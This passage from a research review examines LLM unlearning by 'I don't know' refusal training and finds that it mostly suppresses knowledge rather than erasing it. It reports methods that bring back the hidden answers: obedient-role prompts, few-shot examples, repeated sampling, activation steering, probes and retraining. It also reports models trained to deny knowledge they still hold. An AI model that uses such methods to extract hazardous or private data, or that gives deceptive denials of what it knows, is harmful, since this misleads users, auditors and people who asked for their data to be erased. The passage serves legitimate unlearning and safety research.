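Accuracy on the four-option questions measures forgetting, and random guessing would score 25 per cent. The refusal rate (RR) is the share of 1,200 open questions that the model declines to answer. A pattern-matching program detects the refusals. When checked against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements of 4,000 replies, the program caught 91 per cent of the refusals, and 88 per cent of the replies it flagged were refusals.

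After each refusal, the tester asks "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and requests a yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counts as consistent. The refusal rate after two rounds is then

$$\text{RR2R} = \text{RR}\times\frac{\text{questions refused both times}}{\text{questions refused the first time}}.$$

There is also a multiple-choice test of self-knowledge, in which Gu and colleagues add "I don't know" as a fifth option, then replace it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that picks the fifth option for its meaning should often choose "I don't know" and rarely choose the weather sentence.

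After IDK training with the AP loss, Zephyr-7B-beta, the main test model, refused relatively often, but its multiple-choice accuracy stayed high. Gu and colleagues call these refusals "shallow and deceptive". The appendix gives exact figures for a second model, which is called Llama-3-8B in the table and Qwen3-8B in the text. All values are percentages, and the "both times" column is the product of the two columns before it.

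| Model | Accuracy | Refused | Kept refusing when re-asked | Refused both times | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| IDK training, AP loss | 70.7 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| NPO | 27.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SimNPO | 28.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Gradient difference | 27.8 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

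IDK training raised the refusal rate to two and a half times its previous level and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. But in nearly two thirds of the cases where the model refused, it did not refuse again when asked a second question. After two rounds, the trained model had refused no more often than the original. On multiple-choice questions, it chose the "I don't know" option slightly less often than before training, so learning to decline open questions did not help it decline in this format.

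Models trained with NPO and SimNPO show the opposite pattern. Their accuracy is near chance, but they almost never refuse, and they pick the fifth option regardless of its content. When another test shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19 per cent of the time and the irrelevant sentence, a remark about the weather, 18 per cent, both close to the 20 per cent expected from random choice. The IDK-trained model chose them 22 and 20 per cent of the time, and the original model 10 and 4 per cent, so neither method made the model better at distinguishing an admission of ignorance from an irrelevant sentence.

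Low multiple-choice accuracy can mislead, and *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that evaluations relying on it often overstate success. NPO, for example, also cut the model's correct answers on a set of general-knowledge questions from 1,720 to 519. For IDK training, the risk is instead a test with only open questions, which would count the refusals as forgetting.

The side effects of IDK training also varied between the two models. Zephyr's instruction-following score on CommonsenseQA fell from 99 to 27 per cent, while its MMLU score fell by only one point. The second model's instruction-following score stayed at 100 per cent.

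The 35 per cent is good evidence that the refusal is unstable from one turn to the next, but much weaker evidence that the model lies or would go on to give the hazardous answer. The refusals in the training data were sentences such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which are not claims of ignorance, yet the follow-up question is worded as if the model had said it did not know. If a model that refused in those words still has the knowledge, "no" is a truthful answer, but it is counted in the benchmark as a change of position. A "no" also contains no information about biology.

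The training questions may also explain why the second model's refusal rate was only 15 per cent. Gu and colleagues had another model write questions that asked openly about biological weapons and bioterrorism, but WMDP's questions are a proxy for knowledge of these subjects and need not mention weapons. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues found that refusal training tended to link trigger patterns to "I don't know" and often failed on reworded questions.

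### Is "I don't know" a false statement?

If a model says "I don't know" about something that it answers correctly in another format, the statement is false in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the statement is a lie, because lying usually requires an intention to deceive, and the developer chose the sentence and trained the model to produce it. The developer bears most of the responsibility for its accuracy.

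The wording of the refusals matters in "IDK training" because not all of them are claims of ignorance. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of 100 refusals typical of the method. One of them, "That hasn't been included in my training data," is false for a model that was trained on the data, and it remains false after unlearning because it is a claim about the past. The pool also contains plain claims of ignorance and statements that the model can't answer. Training draws from the pool at random, so the same model learns all three kinds of reply to the same question.

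Developers have good reason to prefer a reply like "I can't discuss that", which is accurate whether or not the weights still hold the answer. They can use it without knowing how well the unlearning worked. Accuracy matters most to people who act on the reply. Someone who asked a company to delete their data and then gets the reply "I don't know" has reason to think the data is gone. An auditor might draw the same conclusion about hazardous knowledge. With "I can't discuss that", both would know to ask what the model still contains. Ordinary users lose nothing, since they get no answer either way. Liu and colleagues' named refusals already follow this approach.

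The case for "I don't know" rests on the aim of unlearning, which is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Such a model might admit ignorance or guess, but it would have no reason to say that a subject was off limits. For a private person, "I can't discuss her" may itself be a disclosure, because it suggests that the model is withholding something. If the unlearning worked, that reply is also more misleading than "I don't know", since the model has nothing to discuss.

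A more philosophical defence is that "know" has no settled meaning for a language model. The same model may pick the right name from four options but fail to produce it without them. A generous reading of "I don't know" is that the model will not produce the answer when asked in this way. But few users would understand it that way, and this reading is hard to maintain if the model retracts the statement one turn later.

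The better wording therefore depends on whether the knowledge is gone. The evidence suggests that IDK training alone suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, so a sentence about what the model will do is more accurate than one about what it knows. Gu and colleagues' definition supports a similar conclusion, because it counts an admission of ignorance as honest only where forgetting has worked. Accordingly, their method, ReVa, disrupts the knowledge with RMU before training the refusal.

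There is little sign so far that training a model to deny some knowledge makes it less truthful in general, which would be a worse problem. TruthfulQA scores hardly changed in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but this is weak evidence because the test was multiple choice, and refusal training barely affects answers in that format.

### Reasoning that contains the answer

In a reasoning model, the contradiction can appear within a single reply, because the model writes out a chain of reasoning before its final answer and the fact it was trained to forget may turn up in either part. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) adapts TOFU to measure both. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for each question about the invented authors, imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about real ones. Yoon, Jeung and No then trained a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the reasoning and the answers, and compared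 three forms of IDK training.

- Answer IDK replaces only the final answer with a refusal and leaves the original reasoning in place.
- Direct IDK replaces both the reasoning and the answer with "I don't know".
- Reasoned IDK replaces the reasoning with new text that considers the question, becomes less and less certain and ends without an answer.

For Answer IDK, the loss on a question $q$ with original reasoning $c$ and refusal $a$ is

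$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q,c,a_{<i}).$$

The reasoning is only context, and its tokens do not count towards the loss. In effect, the model learns to answer "I don't know" after correct reasoning about the author, but this forget loss does not penalize it for generating that reasoning itself.

Yoon and colleagues score forgetting in each part of the reply from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less of the original content remains. They match each original reasoning step with the closest step in the new text, because a model may keep the content but change the order. They also use GPT-4o to judge how much of the answer the reasoning retains or hints at.

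| Training | Answer, 1% set | Reasoning, 1% set | Answer, 10% set | Reasoning, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Direct IDK | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

On the 1 per cent forget set, Answer IDK hid the answer best but left the reasoning almost unchanged. If a product displayed only the final answer, this model would seem to have forgotten very well. On the 10 per cent set, none of the three versions hid even the answers well.

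Reasoned IDK had the best average of the three on every forget set when utility was included, although its utility was the lowest, at 0.60 on the 1 per cent set compared with 0.68 for Answer IDK. It also raises the honesty problem in a new form, because its training text is an invented account of trying and failing to remember something. A reader who relies on the written reasoning to understand how the model reached its reply would be relying on a story the model was trained to produce.

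The refusals also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with the reasoning left out or cut to one short sentence. After four passes over the 1 per cent set, Direct IDK seemed to have removed the answers when the model reasoned normally, but the replies still overlapped heavily with the true answers when it did not. Most of the other methods showed a similar gap, so this weakness is not unique to refusals. All these results come from one model of moderate size and from reasoning written by GPT-4o, which may differ from what a model would write on its own.

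### Other languages

Translating a question replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning. Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU and the refusal templates into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and used DPO to train models to refuse questions about 1 per cent of TOFU's fictitious authors. They ran the main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and repeated them on Gemma2-9B.

Word overlap is a poor measure across languages, so they used a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. For a reply $x$ and a true answer $y$, the score is

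$$S(x,y)=\frac{P_E(x,y)+P_E(y,x)}{2}\,\big(1-P_C(x,y)\big)\big(1-P_N(x,y)\big),$$

where $P_E$, $P_C$ and $P_N$ are the probabilities that the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators agreed with this model's assessments 89 per cent of the time on average. In the three languages where Xiang and colleagues also checked ROUGE, it agreed with the annotators on only 62 to 68 per cent of replies.

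The clearest results come from models that learned the same facts in three languages and then unlearned them only in English. The table gives scores out of 100 on the forget set before and after unlearning, averaged over five random choices of authors.

| Languages of the facts | English | Second language | Third language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Russian | 97 → 4 | Chinese: 97 → 88 | Russian: 87 → 83 |
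| English, German, Russian | 95 → 4 | German: 92 → 45 | Russian: 94 → 84 |
| English, Chinese, Turkish | 96 → 4 | Chinese: 95 → 85 | Turkish: 80 → 31 |

All three models would seem almost completely successful if they were tested only in English, but they still answered most questions correctly in Chinese and Russian. The 4-point fall in Russian is smaller than the 7-point margin of error, so the training may have had no effect there.

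Refusals carried over much better to German and Turkish, but between a third and a half of the original score still remained. Xiang and colleagues attribute the better transfer partly to the Latin script these languages share with English. German is also closely related to English. When they trained the first model to refuse in all three of its languages, the scores fell by 96, 94 and 85 points. A developer can therefore extend the refusal to other languages, but has to train the model in each one. Gradient ascent and NPO had the same limitation.

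Unlearning in English cut one model's Turkish score from 99 to 44, even though the model had learned the facts only in Turkish and scored 11 when asked about them in English. Xiang and colleagues suspect that questions in different languages lead to a shared internal representation, and that the model often fails only when it has to put the answer into words. They tested this on models that had not yet gone through unlearning by asking questions in one language and requesting answers in the language in which the model had learned the facts. For a model that had learned them in English, this raised the score on German questions by 61 points, so a poor score in one language is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

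The activations fit this explanation. Xiang and colleagues found that activations before and after unlearning were closely aligned in the early and middle layers and differed mainly in the later layers, where the model prepares its output. This suggested that the training had mostly added a signal that suppresses answers, and that it might be possible to cancel that signal.

The researchers estimated this signal without using the forgotten authors. They started from the model that still knew everyone, trained a second model to refuse questions about a different group of authors, and recorded the average change in its activations. Subtracting that change from the first unlearned model's activations recovered about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge on Qwen and 90 per cent on Gemma. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect. An average change computed from English questions also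 raised the scores in the other four languages.

The direction came from other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing facts, and the model must still have held them. The result also suggests that much of what DPO changed was a general tendency to refuse, with little that was specific to the authors the model was meant to forget.

The recovery figures are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the correction's strength based on its results on the forget set. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of a hosted chatbot don't have. As always with TOFU, the model learned the facts in a late stage of fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues caution that knowledge from a model's original training may respond differently.

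## What stays in the weights after refusal training

When Xiang and colleagues cancelled a general tendency to refuse, many of the forgotten answers came back, so the weights must still have held them. This is unsurprising, because the IDK loss trains the model to begin its reply with a refusal and does very little to remove the fact behind the true answer.

### A three-token example

Suppose a short version of the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre has the answer "Mostly historical fiction" and the refusal "I don't know", and that each is exactly three tokens long. With $q$ for the question, the forget term is

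$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log p(\text{I}\mid q)+\log p(\text{don't}\mid q,\text{I})+\log p(\text{know}\mid q,\text{I don't})\big].$$

The probability of the true answer is a product of three factors:

$$p(\text{Mostly}\mid q)\times p(\text{historical}\mid q,\text{Mostly})\times p(\text{fiction}\mid q,\text{Mostly historical}).$$

The expressions for the probability of "I don't know" and of the true answer share only one context, the question by itself, where "I" and "Mostly" compete for probability as the first token. The other two factors of the true answer depend on contexts in which the answer already starts with "Mostly", and these never occur in the altered forget set. For example, training could cut the probability of "Mostly" from 0.95 to 0.01 and leave the other two factors unchanged.

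| Probability of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Mostly", given the question | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| "historical", given "Mostly" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "fiction", given "Mostly historical" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The whole answer | 0.86 | 0.009 |
| The last two tokens, given "Mostly" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model will almost always refuse to answer the question. But if its reply starts with "Mostly", it will finish the answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, the same rate as before refusal training. Gradient ascent and NPO train on the whole true answer, so they lower all three factors directly.

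In a real model the later factors might change too, because every prediction depends on the same weights. Yuan and colleagues measured this on TOFU by averaging the probabilities of the true answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The table gives their results for the 1, 5 and 10 per cent forget sets, in that order. All three methods used the ordinary retain loss.

| Method | Overlap of replies with true answers (ROUGE) | Average token probability of true answers |
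|---|---|---|
| IDK training | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.60 / 0.74 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.36 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.49 / 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.13 |

The model with IDK training has forgotten far more than the NPO model when judged by its replies, but far less when judged by the probabilities.

The probabilities fell somewhat under IDK training, partly because of general damage. On the 5 per cent set, the average for authors the model should remember also dropped, to 0.74. The later tokens of the forgotten answers may have become harder to predict, depending on how the probabilities were averaged. If the figure is a plain average over 20 tokens, the first token can account for a fall of at most 0.05, so the later ones must have changed as well. But Yuan and colleagues also say they follow TOFU's length-adjusted probability, which is a geometric mean.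 A first token at 0.002 would then be enough to bring an otherwise certain 20-token answer down to 0.73. Either way, most of the answer remains easy for the model to predict once it has the beginning.

A related effect appears in models that are only instructed to act ignorant. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) tells a model that handles images and text to treat an answer as unknown, then uses it as a teacher for a second model. The teacher still tended to complete the answer once part of it was in place, so the method has to block the answer's tokens before the second model learns from it.

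### What would count as erasure

The strictest definition comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but if it had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the answer, the condition is

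$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Nobody can compute $I$ for a large model, so researchers use various methods to try to extract the answer. Extracting it is good evidence that the model still contains it, provided the test itself didn't supply it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the test was too weak.

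Looser definitions of unlearning depend on who is trying to recover the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* ties its levels of unlearning to types of attacker. Suppression protects against attackers who can only send the model ordinary queries. Weakening the knowledge's traces in the model makes recovery harder for attackers with partial access to its internals, but still possible.

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. A model could meet this standard for erasure and still fail Deeb and Roger's, because a little retraining might restore the fact.

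### Changed prompts bring back answers about real people

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested IDK training directly in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (They are not the team behind *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*.) They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about 10, 20 or 30 famous people and tested all three models on the same 10 people. They repeated the test with changed prompts. One kind told the model to play a completely obedient assistant, and another added solved example questions on the same subject. Before unlearning, the model's ROUGE score was 0.79.

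| People in the forget set | Plain question | Obedient role | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Refusal training on 10 people had no visible effect on the score. Training on 30 cut the score by more than 40 per cent, but either change to the prompt restored it in full. The obedient-role prompt contains no facts about anyone, so the answers must have come from the weights.

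By contrast, the model trained with gradient ascent scored 0.27 on plain questions for the same 30 people, and its score fell to 0.16 and 0.02 with the changed prompts. The score rose to 0.54 when Chen and colleagues altered the model's activations instead, so this model had also kept some of the knowledge. They conclude that refusal-based methods may be less robust than methods that try to remove the knowledge.

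The results for TOFU are better. A model with IDK training on the 5 per cent forget set scored 0.21 on short-answer versions of the questions, down from 0.73 before unlearning. The most effective changed prompt raised the score only to 0.32. Chen and colleagues suspect that TOFU is easier to unlearn because the developer has the exact text the model learned the facts from. For famous people, those texts are scattered across the original training data.

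This seems to conflict with the high token probabilities that Yuan and colleagues found on TOFU, but their measure always supplies the opening words of the true answer. A prompt that encourages obedience may stop the model from refusing without supplying those words. Chen and colleagues also sampled 50 replies to each TOFU question. The replies scored 0.20 on average, but the best reply to each question averaged 0.68. Some of these best replies were probably lucky guesses, since the sampling settings favoured variety.

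### How an output can ignore what the activations carry

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's output can reveal almost nothing about a fact while its activations still encode it. The theorem concerns the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies an activation vector $R$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector to get one logit per token.

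1. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing.
2. There may be a direction $v$ in activation space that the matrix turns into nearly the same addition to every logit. Moving the activation along $v$ then hardly affects the output. The largest departure from an equal addition is $\varepsilon=\min_\lambda\max_i|(Wv)_i-\lambda|$.
3. Suppose a fact $S$ determines how far the activation lies along $v$. Call this distance $\mu_S$, and add random noise with variance $\tau^2$.
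4. Anyone who reads the activation can then learn about $S$, while someone who sees only the output $Z$, given the text so far $C$, learns very little:

$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The first bound does not contain $\varepsilon$, so making the output independent of $v$ does not change it.

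For example, suppose a tiny model's activation has two coordinates, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and its vocabulary has two tokens with logits $r_1+3r_2$ and $-r_1+3r_2$. The output probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, $2r_1$, so $r_2$ doesn't affect them. If $r_2$ is $+1$ when an author writes historical fiction and $-1$ when she writes romance, anyone who can read $r_2$ can tell her genre, even though it can't be inferred from the output.

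If the activation is noisy and its signal is Gaussian with 15 times the variance of the noise, the activation carries at least 2 bits of information about the fact, enough to pick out one of four equally likely options. If the noise has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the output carries at most about 0.002 bits.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that any training method produces it. The lower bound also requires a signal that varies continuously. For a fact with only a few possible values, $N$ is zero and the bound is vacuous, although the two-coordinate example shows that the gap can exist in that case too.

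IDK training does not penalise the model for keeping Montenegro's genre in its activations. The first token of the refusal is "I" whatever the genre, so the model can minimise the forget loss by making its output insensitive to the genre. Removing the genre from the activations as well would not lower the loss further.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

To test whether real models behave this way, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information from another model's activations. Earlier probes mostly chose between a few options, but these generate text. Each probe is an output layer that starts as a copy of the model's own and learns to produce forget-set answers from one layer's activations. The researchers trained the probes on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and tested them on the rest.

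The tests covered gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and two newer methods, SURE and SAM, though not every method was tested on every benchmark. They did not include IDK training. One question in MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. The NPO model's answer was 2004 and the SimNPO model's was 2000, but probes a few layers below the output produced 2005 in both cases.

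The same pattern appeared on TOFU and on WMDP's biology questions. On WMDP, the generative probes recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO and SimNPO models, even though RMU looked the most successful by multiple-choice accuracy, with 31 per cent compared with about 42 per cent for the other two.

A probe can overestimate or underestimate the knowledge left in the weights. The test questions probably concern many of the same authors and articles as the training questions, so a probe could learn some answers from its own training. Running the same probe on a retain model would show how much it learns this way. Deeb and Roger point out that simple probes find little knowledge in RMU models, even though adversarial prompts can still extract it. A probe detects only the information present in the activations for a given input, which may be less than the weights contain.

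### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A relearning test checks whether an unlearned model's knowledge returns after brief retraining. The retraining may itself teach the facts again, and the MUSE-News results suggest that it does. After 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, the gradient difference model scored 73 for reproducing articles word for word, up from 23 after unlearning. The original model had scored only 56, so retraining must have done more than restore what that model had memorized.

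Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from the weights, using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They had the model unlearn all of the facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had removed the information, the retrained model should have done no better than guessing on those 157. They also retrained the original model in the same way, so that they would not count any benefit from practising the question format as recovered knowledge.

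The test covered gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5 per cent. For facts from the models' original training, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88 per cent of the pre-unlearning accuracy, whichever unlearning method had been used. They have since described current unlearning techniques as much closer to refusal training than to information removal. This comparison relies on their assumption that refusal training leaves the information in place, but they did not test IDK training itself.

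*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test on more methods. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B scored 66% on the WMDP questions and 63% on the years of events.

| Method | WMDP, unlearned | WMDP, retrained | Years, unlearned | Years, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29 | 67 | 26 | 51 |
| Gradient difference | 31 | 62 | 26 | 68 |
| RMU | 30 | 65 | 24 | 68 |
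| False answers | 26 | 52 | 18 | 66 |
| NPO | 36 | 58 | 27 | 68 |
| KUnBR | 29 | 39 | 26 | 36 |

Guo and colleagues explain the recovery with what they call cover layers. They propose that unlearning changes a few layers so that they mask the knowledge, while the other layers still hold it and the mask keeps further training from reaching them. Their own method, KUnBR, tries to get around the mask. Much less knowledge recovers after KUnBR, which fits their explanation but could also fit others. In their illustration, a masked model outputs a private address after retraining, while a model treated with KUnBR replies "I don't know". They did not test a method that trains a model to give this reply.

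Facts from a late round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove, which matters for any conclusions drawn from TOFU. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and fine-tuned models on them. After they corrected an error in this data set, retraining no longer brought the forgotten birthdays back. They therefore warn that evaluations on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how robust unlearning is. But Guo and colleagues recovered invented birthdays, for example from 24 to 87 per cent after gradient ascent, so the evidence conflicts.

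Whether suppression appears to survive retraining can depend on the retraining data. In a small controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports on a model with a memorised secret that an edit to the weights had suppressed. Training on the secret itself, which gives the model the answer, raised the secret's probability above 0.9 within three steps, wherever the edit had been made. Fifty steps of training on other text from the same domain never raised it above 0.003.

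### Disabling the refusal

If a refusal hides the knowledge, turning off the refusal should reveal it. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing that direction means replacing each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a-(a\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. The model then tends to comply with requests it would have declined.

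A 2026 experiment applied this to six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned WMDP's biology material by a different method. One version came from IDK training with the answer-preservation loss. The experimenter first checked whether removing the direction stopped each model from refusing harmful requests. It did so cleanly only in a variant of RMU, whose refusal rate fell from 98 per cent to zero. That model's accuracy on the biology questions did not recover, and the statistical margin ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

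This is weak evidence against the idea that refusals hide knowledge. RMU does not train a model to refuse, so there was no particular reason to expect its forgetting to depend on refusals. The accuracy measure also compares only the four answer options, so a refusal cannot block an answer, and removing refusals need not raise accuracy.

The experiment was inconclusive for IDK training because the trained model had no working refusal to disable. The original Llama model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests, but the version with IDK training refused none. The unlearning had apparently destroyed the model's ordinary safety refusals.

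The same experiment included two other attempts to recover the knowledge. One removed the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations on forget-set prompts. The other fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 73 per cent.

| Method | After unlearning | Difference removed | Trained on mathematics |
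|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28 | 54 | 70 |
| NPO | 27 | 56 | 49 |
| IDK training, AP loss | 35 | 42 | 40 |

On these figures, the least knowledge was recovered from the model with IDK training, but one damaged model isn't enough to show that IDK training removes more knowledge than RMU. The model scored only 47 per cent on the general exam MMLU, far below the 64 per cent that Yuan and colleagues measured for the original, so it was broadly damaged. Its low score on the biology questions is also unusual, because Gu and colleagues found that the same kind of training left multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged.

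Accuracy can overstate recovery too. After removing the difference in activations, the experimenter read samples of the explanations that RMU and its variant gave for newly correct answers. Only 40 to 47 per cent supported the chosen answer. The others contradicted it, made no sense or gave no support for it. The NPO model produced incoherent text throughout, so its higher scores may not reflect usable knowledge.

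Xiang and colleagues' experiment remains the better test of whether refusals hide answers, because it used models trained with DPO to refuse and measured full answers instead of option letters. The result is strong evidence that, at least for DPO on TOFU, much of the apparent forgetting was refusal to give facts that were still in the weights.

### The case that some methods do erase

Dingeto disputes the view that all current unlearning is suppression. He adapts a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. He gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its activation $x_j$ at the end of each option. He computes $w$, the average difference between the activation for the right option and those for the wrong ones, from questions the model is known to answer correctly. On a new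 question, he takes the option with the largest $x_j\cdot w$ as the one the model "recognises".

This readout finds answers that a model has learned but doesn't give. One model answered correctly only when the prompt contained a password, but Dingeto's method identified the right option 93 per cent of the time without the password. For questions a model can't answer, the method is right about 30 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

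Unlearning with RMU reduced recognition from 85 to 39 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, where the level for unknown questions was 35 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, recognition fell from 85 to 36 per cent with RMU and to 38 per cent with NPO. Dingeto takes this as a sign that these methods erase knowledge. He claims only that a model in use cannot access the knowledge, and accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

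That standard is reasonable for a company that serves a model through a website and keeps the weights to itself, but poor for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Even when the weights are private, whether a model meets the standard depends on how hard someone tries to extract the answer. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that 19 per cent of the NPO model's replies implied the true answer. When they sampled up to 64 replies to each question, without changing the weights, the leakage score rose to 76, compared with 84 for the original model. RMU's score rose from 17 to 97. Luck or errors by the automatic judge must account for some of these hits, since the RMU model outscored the original, which had unlearned nothing.

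Two studies of RMU on Zephyr-7B-beta disagree because they measure the remaining knowledge differently. Dingeto's readout, which uses one fixed direction that separates right from wrong options, fell from 91 to 46 per cent. Reisizadeh and colleagues still extracted substantial hazardous content from the model's activations by training an entire output layer on forget-set answers. Such a layer can find information stored in other forms, but it can also learn some of that information during training. RMU may have scrambled the signal that marks an answer as correct without removing everything else about the subject.

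Dingeto did not test IDK training, but by his definition it fairly clearly concealed knowledge about famous people rather than erasing it, because Chen and colleagues restored those answers just by changing the prompt. For TOFU's invented authors, changing the prompt had little effect, so the same definition might count IDK training as erasure, though the probabilities reported by Yuan and colleagues and the recovery by Xiang and colleagues are evidence against that. The case against IDK training is therefore strongest for facts from a model's original training, and it does not depend on the relearning studies, which mostly tested other methods.

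### Does a refusal satisfy an erasure request?

It is unsettled whether the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR extends to a model's weights. If it does, a company that uses IDK training to comply with an erasure request has to argue that the person's data is gone, or that what remains no longer counts as personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, addresses the second argument in general terms in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or another person. National regulators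 decide case by case and may consider evidence such as the model's resistance to state-of-the-art attacks.

This is a test of anonymity and does not settle whether refusals are acceptable or how to comply with Article 17. If the test is applied to IDK training, refusing a direct question is not enough to pass. Changed prompts restored the answers about famous people, and rephrasing a prompt is surely a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Information about a private individual who appears in only a few training documents might be harder to recover, but the company would need to demonstrate that.

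It is harder to say whether probes and retraining count as means reasonably likely to be used. Ordinary users of a hosted chatbot can't use either method, but the company can, and the EDPB's wording explicitly includes the company's own means. If a model's weights are public, anyone can use both. A company could still argue that nobody is reasonably likely to go to such trouble over one person's address, and a regulator might accept this argument for some data but not for other data.

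Yuan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning fits the right to be forgotten better than a filter does, because a filter leaves the original weights unchanged. That holds if fine-tuning removes the data from the weights. If it mainly teaches the model to refuse, the company still has a model that contains the data, so fine-tuning and filtering differ much less legally than they do technically.

A refusal may still have some legal value. Companies often justify training on personal data by their "legitimate interest", which they must balance against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB's opinion allows measures that reduce the impact on those people to count in the company's favour, and IDK training could plausibly be one. But the opinion distinguishes such measures from those the law already requires. It also restates, as Velli (2024) notes, that people can request erasure under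 Article 17 when a company has processed their data unlawfully.

Whether training removes personal data from a model or only suppresses it has legal and financial consequences. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model if the company can show that doing so no longer involves personal data. If the data is still in the model, the company may be processing it whenever the model runs, and it needs a legal basis for doing so even if every reply about the person is "I don't know".

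## What a fixed refusal reveals

Even if training removed a fact from the weights, anyone who asked about it would still see the refusal, and could learn something from which questions the model refuses. How much they learn depends a little on the wording of the refusal and much more on how the model replies to other questions.

### Pools of refusals

The pools from which researchers draw refusals have become larger and more specific since TOFU.

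| Pool | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 100 | "I'm not certain about that." |
| Bae and colleagues | 229 | "I don't have that at hand." |
| RULE, from Zhang and colleagues | TOFU's 100, rewritten | "I'm not certain about Stephen King." |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 | "My guidelines do not allow me to answer", then the user's question |

Bae and colleagues put a detector in front of a model and had GPT-4o write its 229 refusals. RULE's pool of refusals came from asking a language model to work the forgotten person's name into each of TOFU's refusal sentences. Yang and colleagues found the older refusals mechanical and unrelated to what the user had asked, so they had GPT-5.2 write templates that repeat the whole question. Many of the templates also give copyright or privacy as the reason for refusing.

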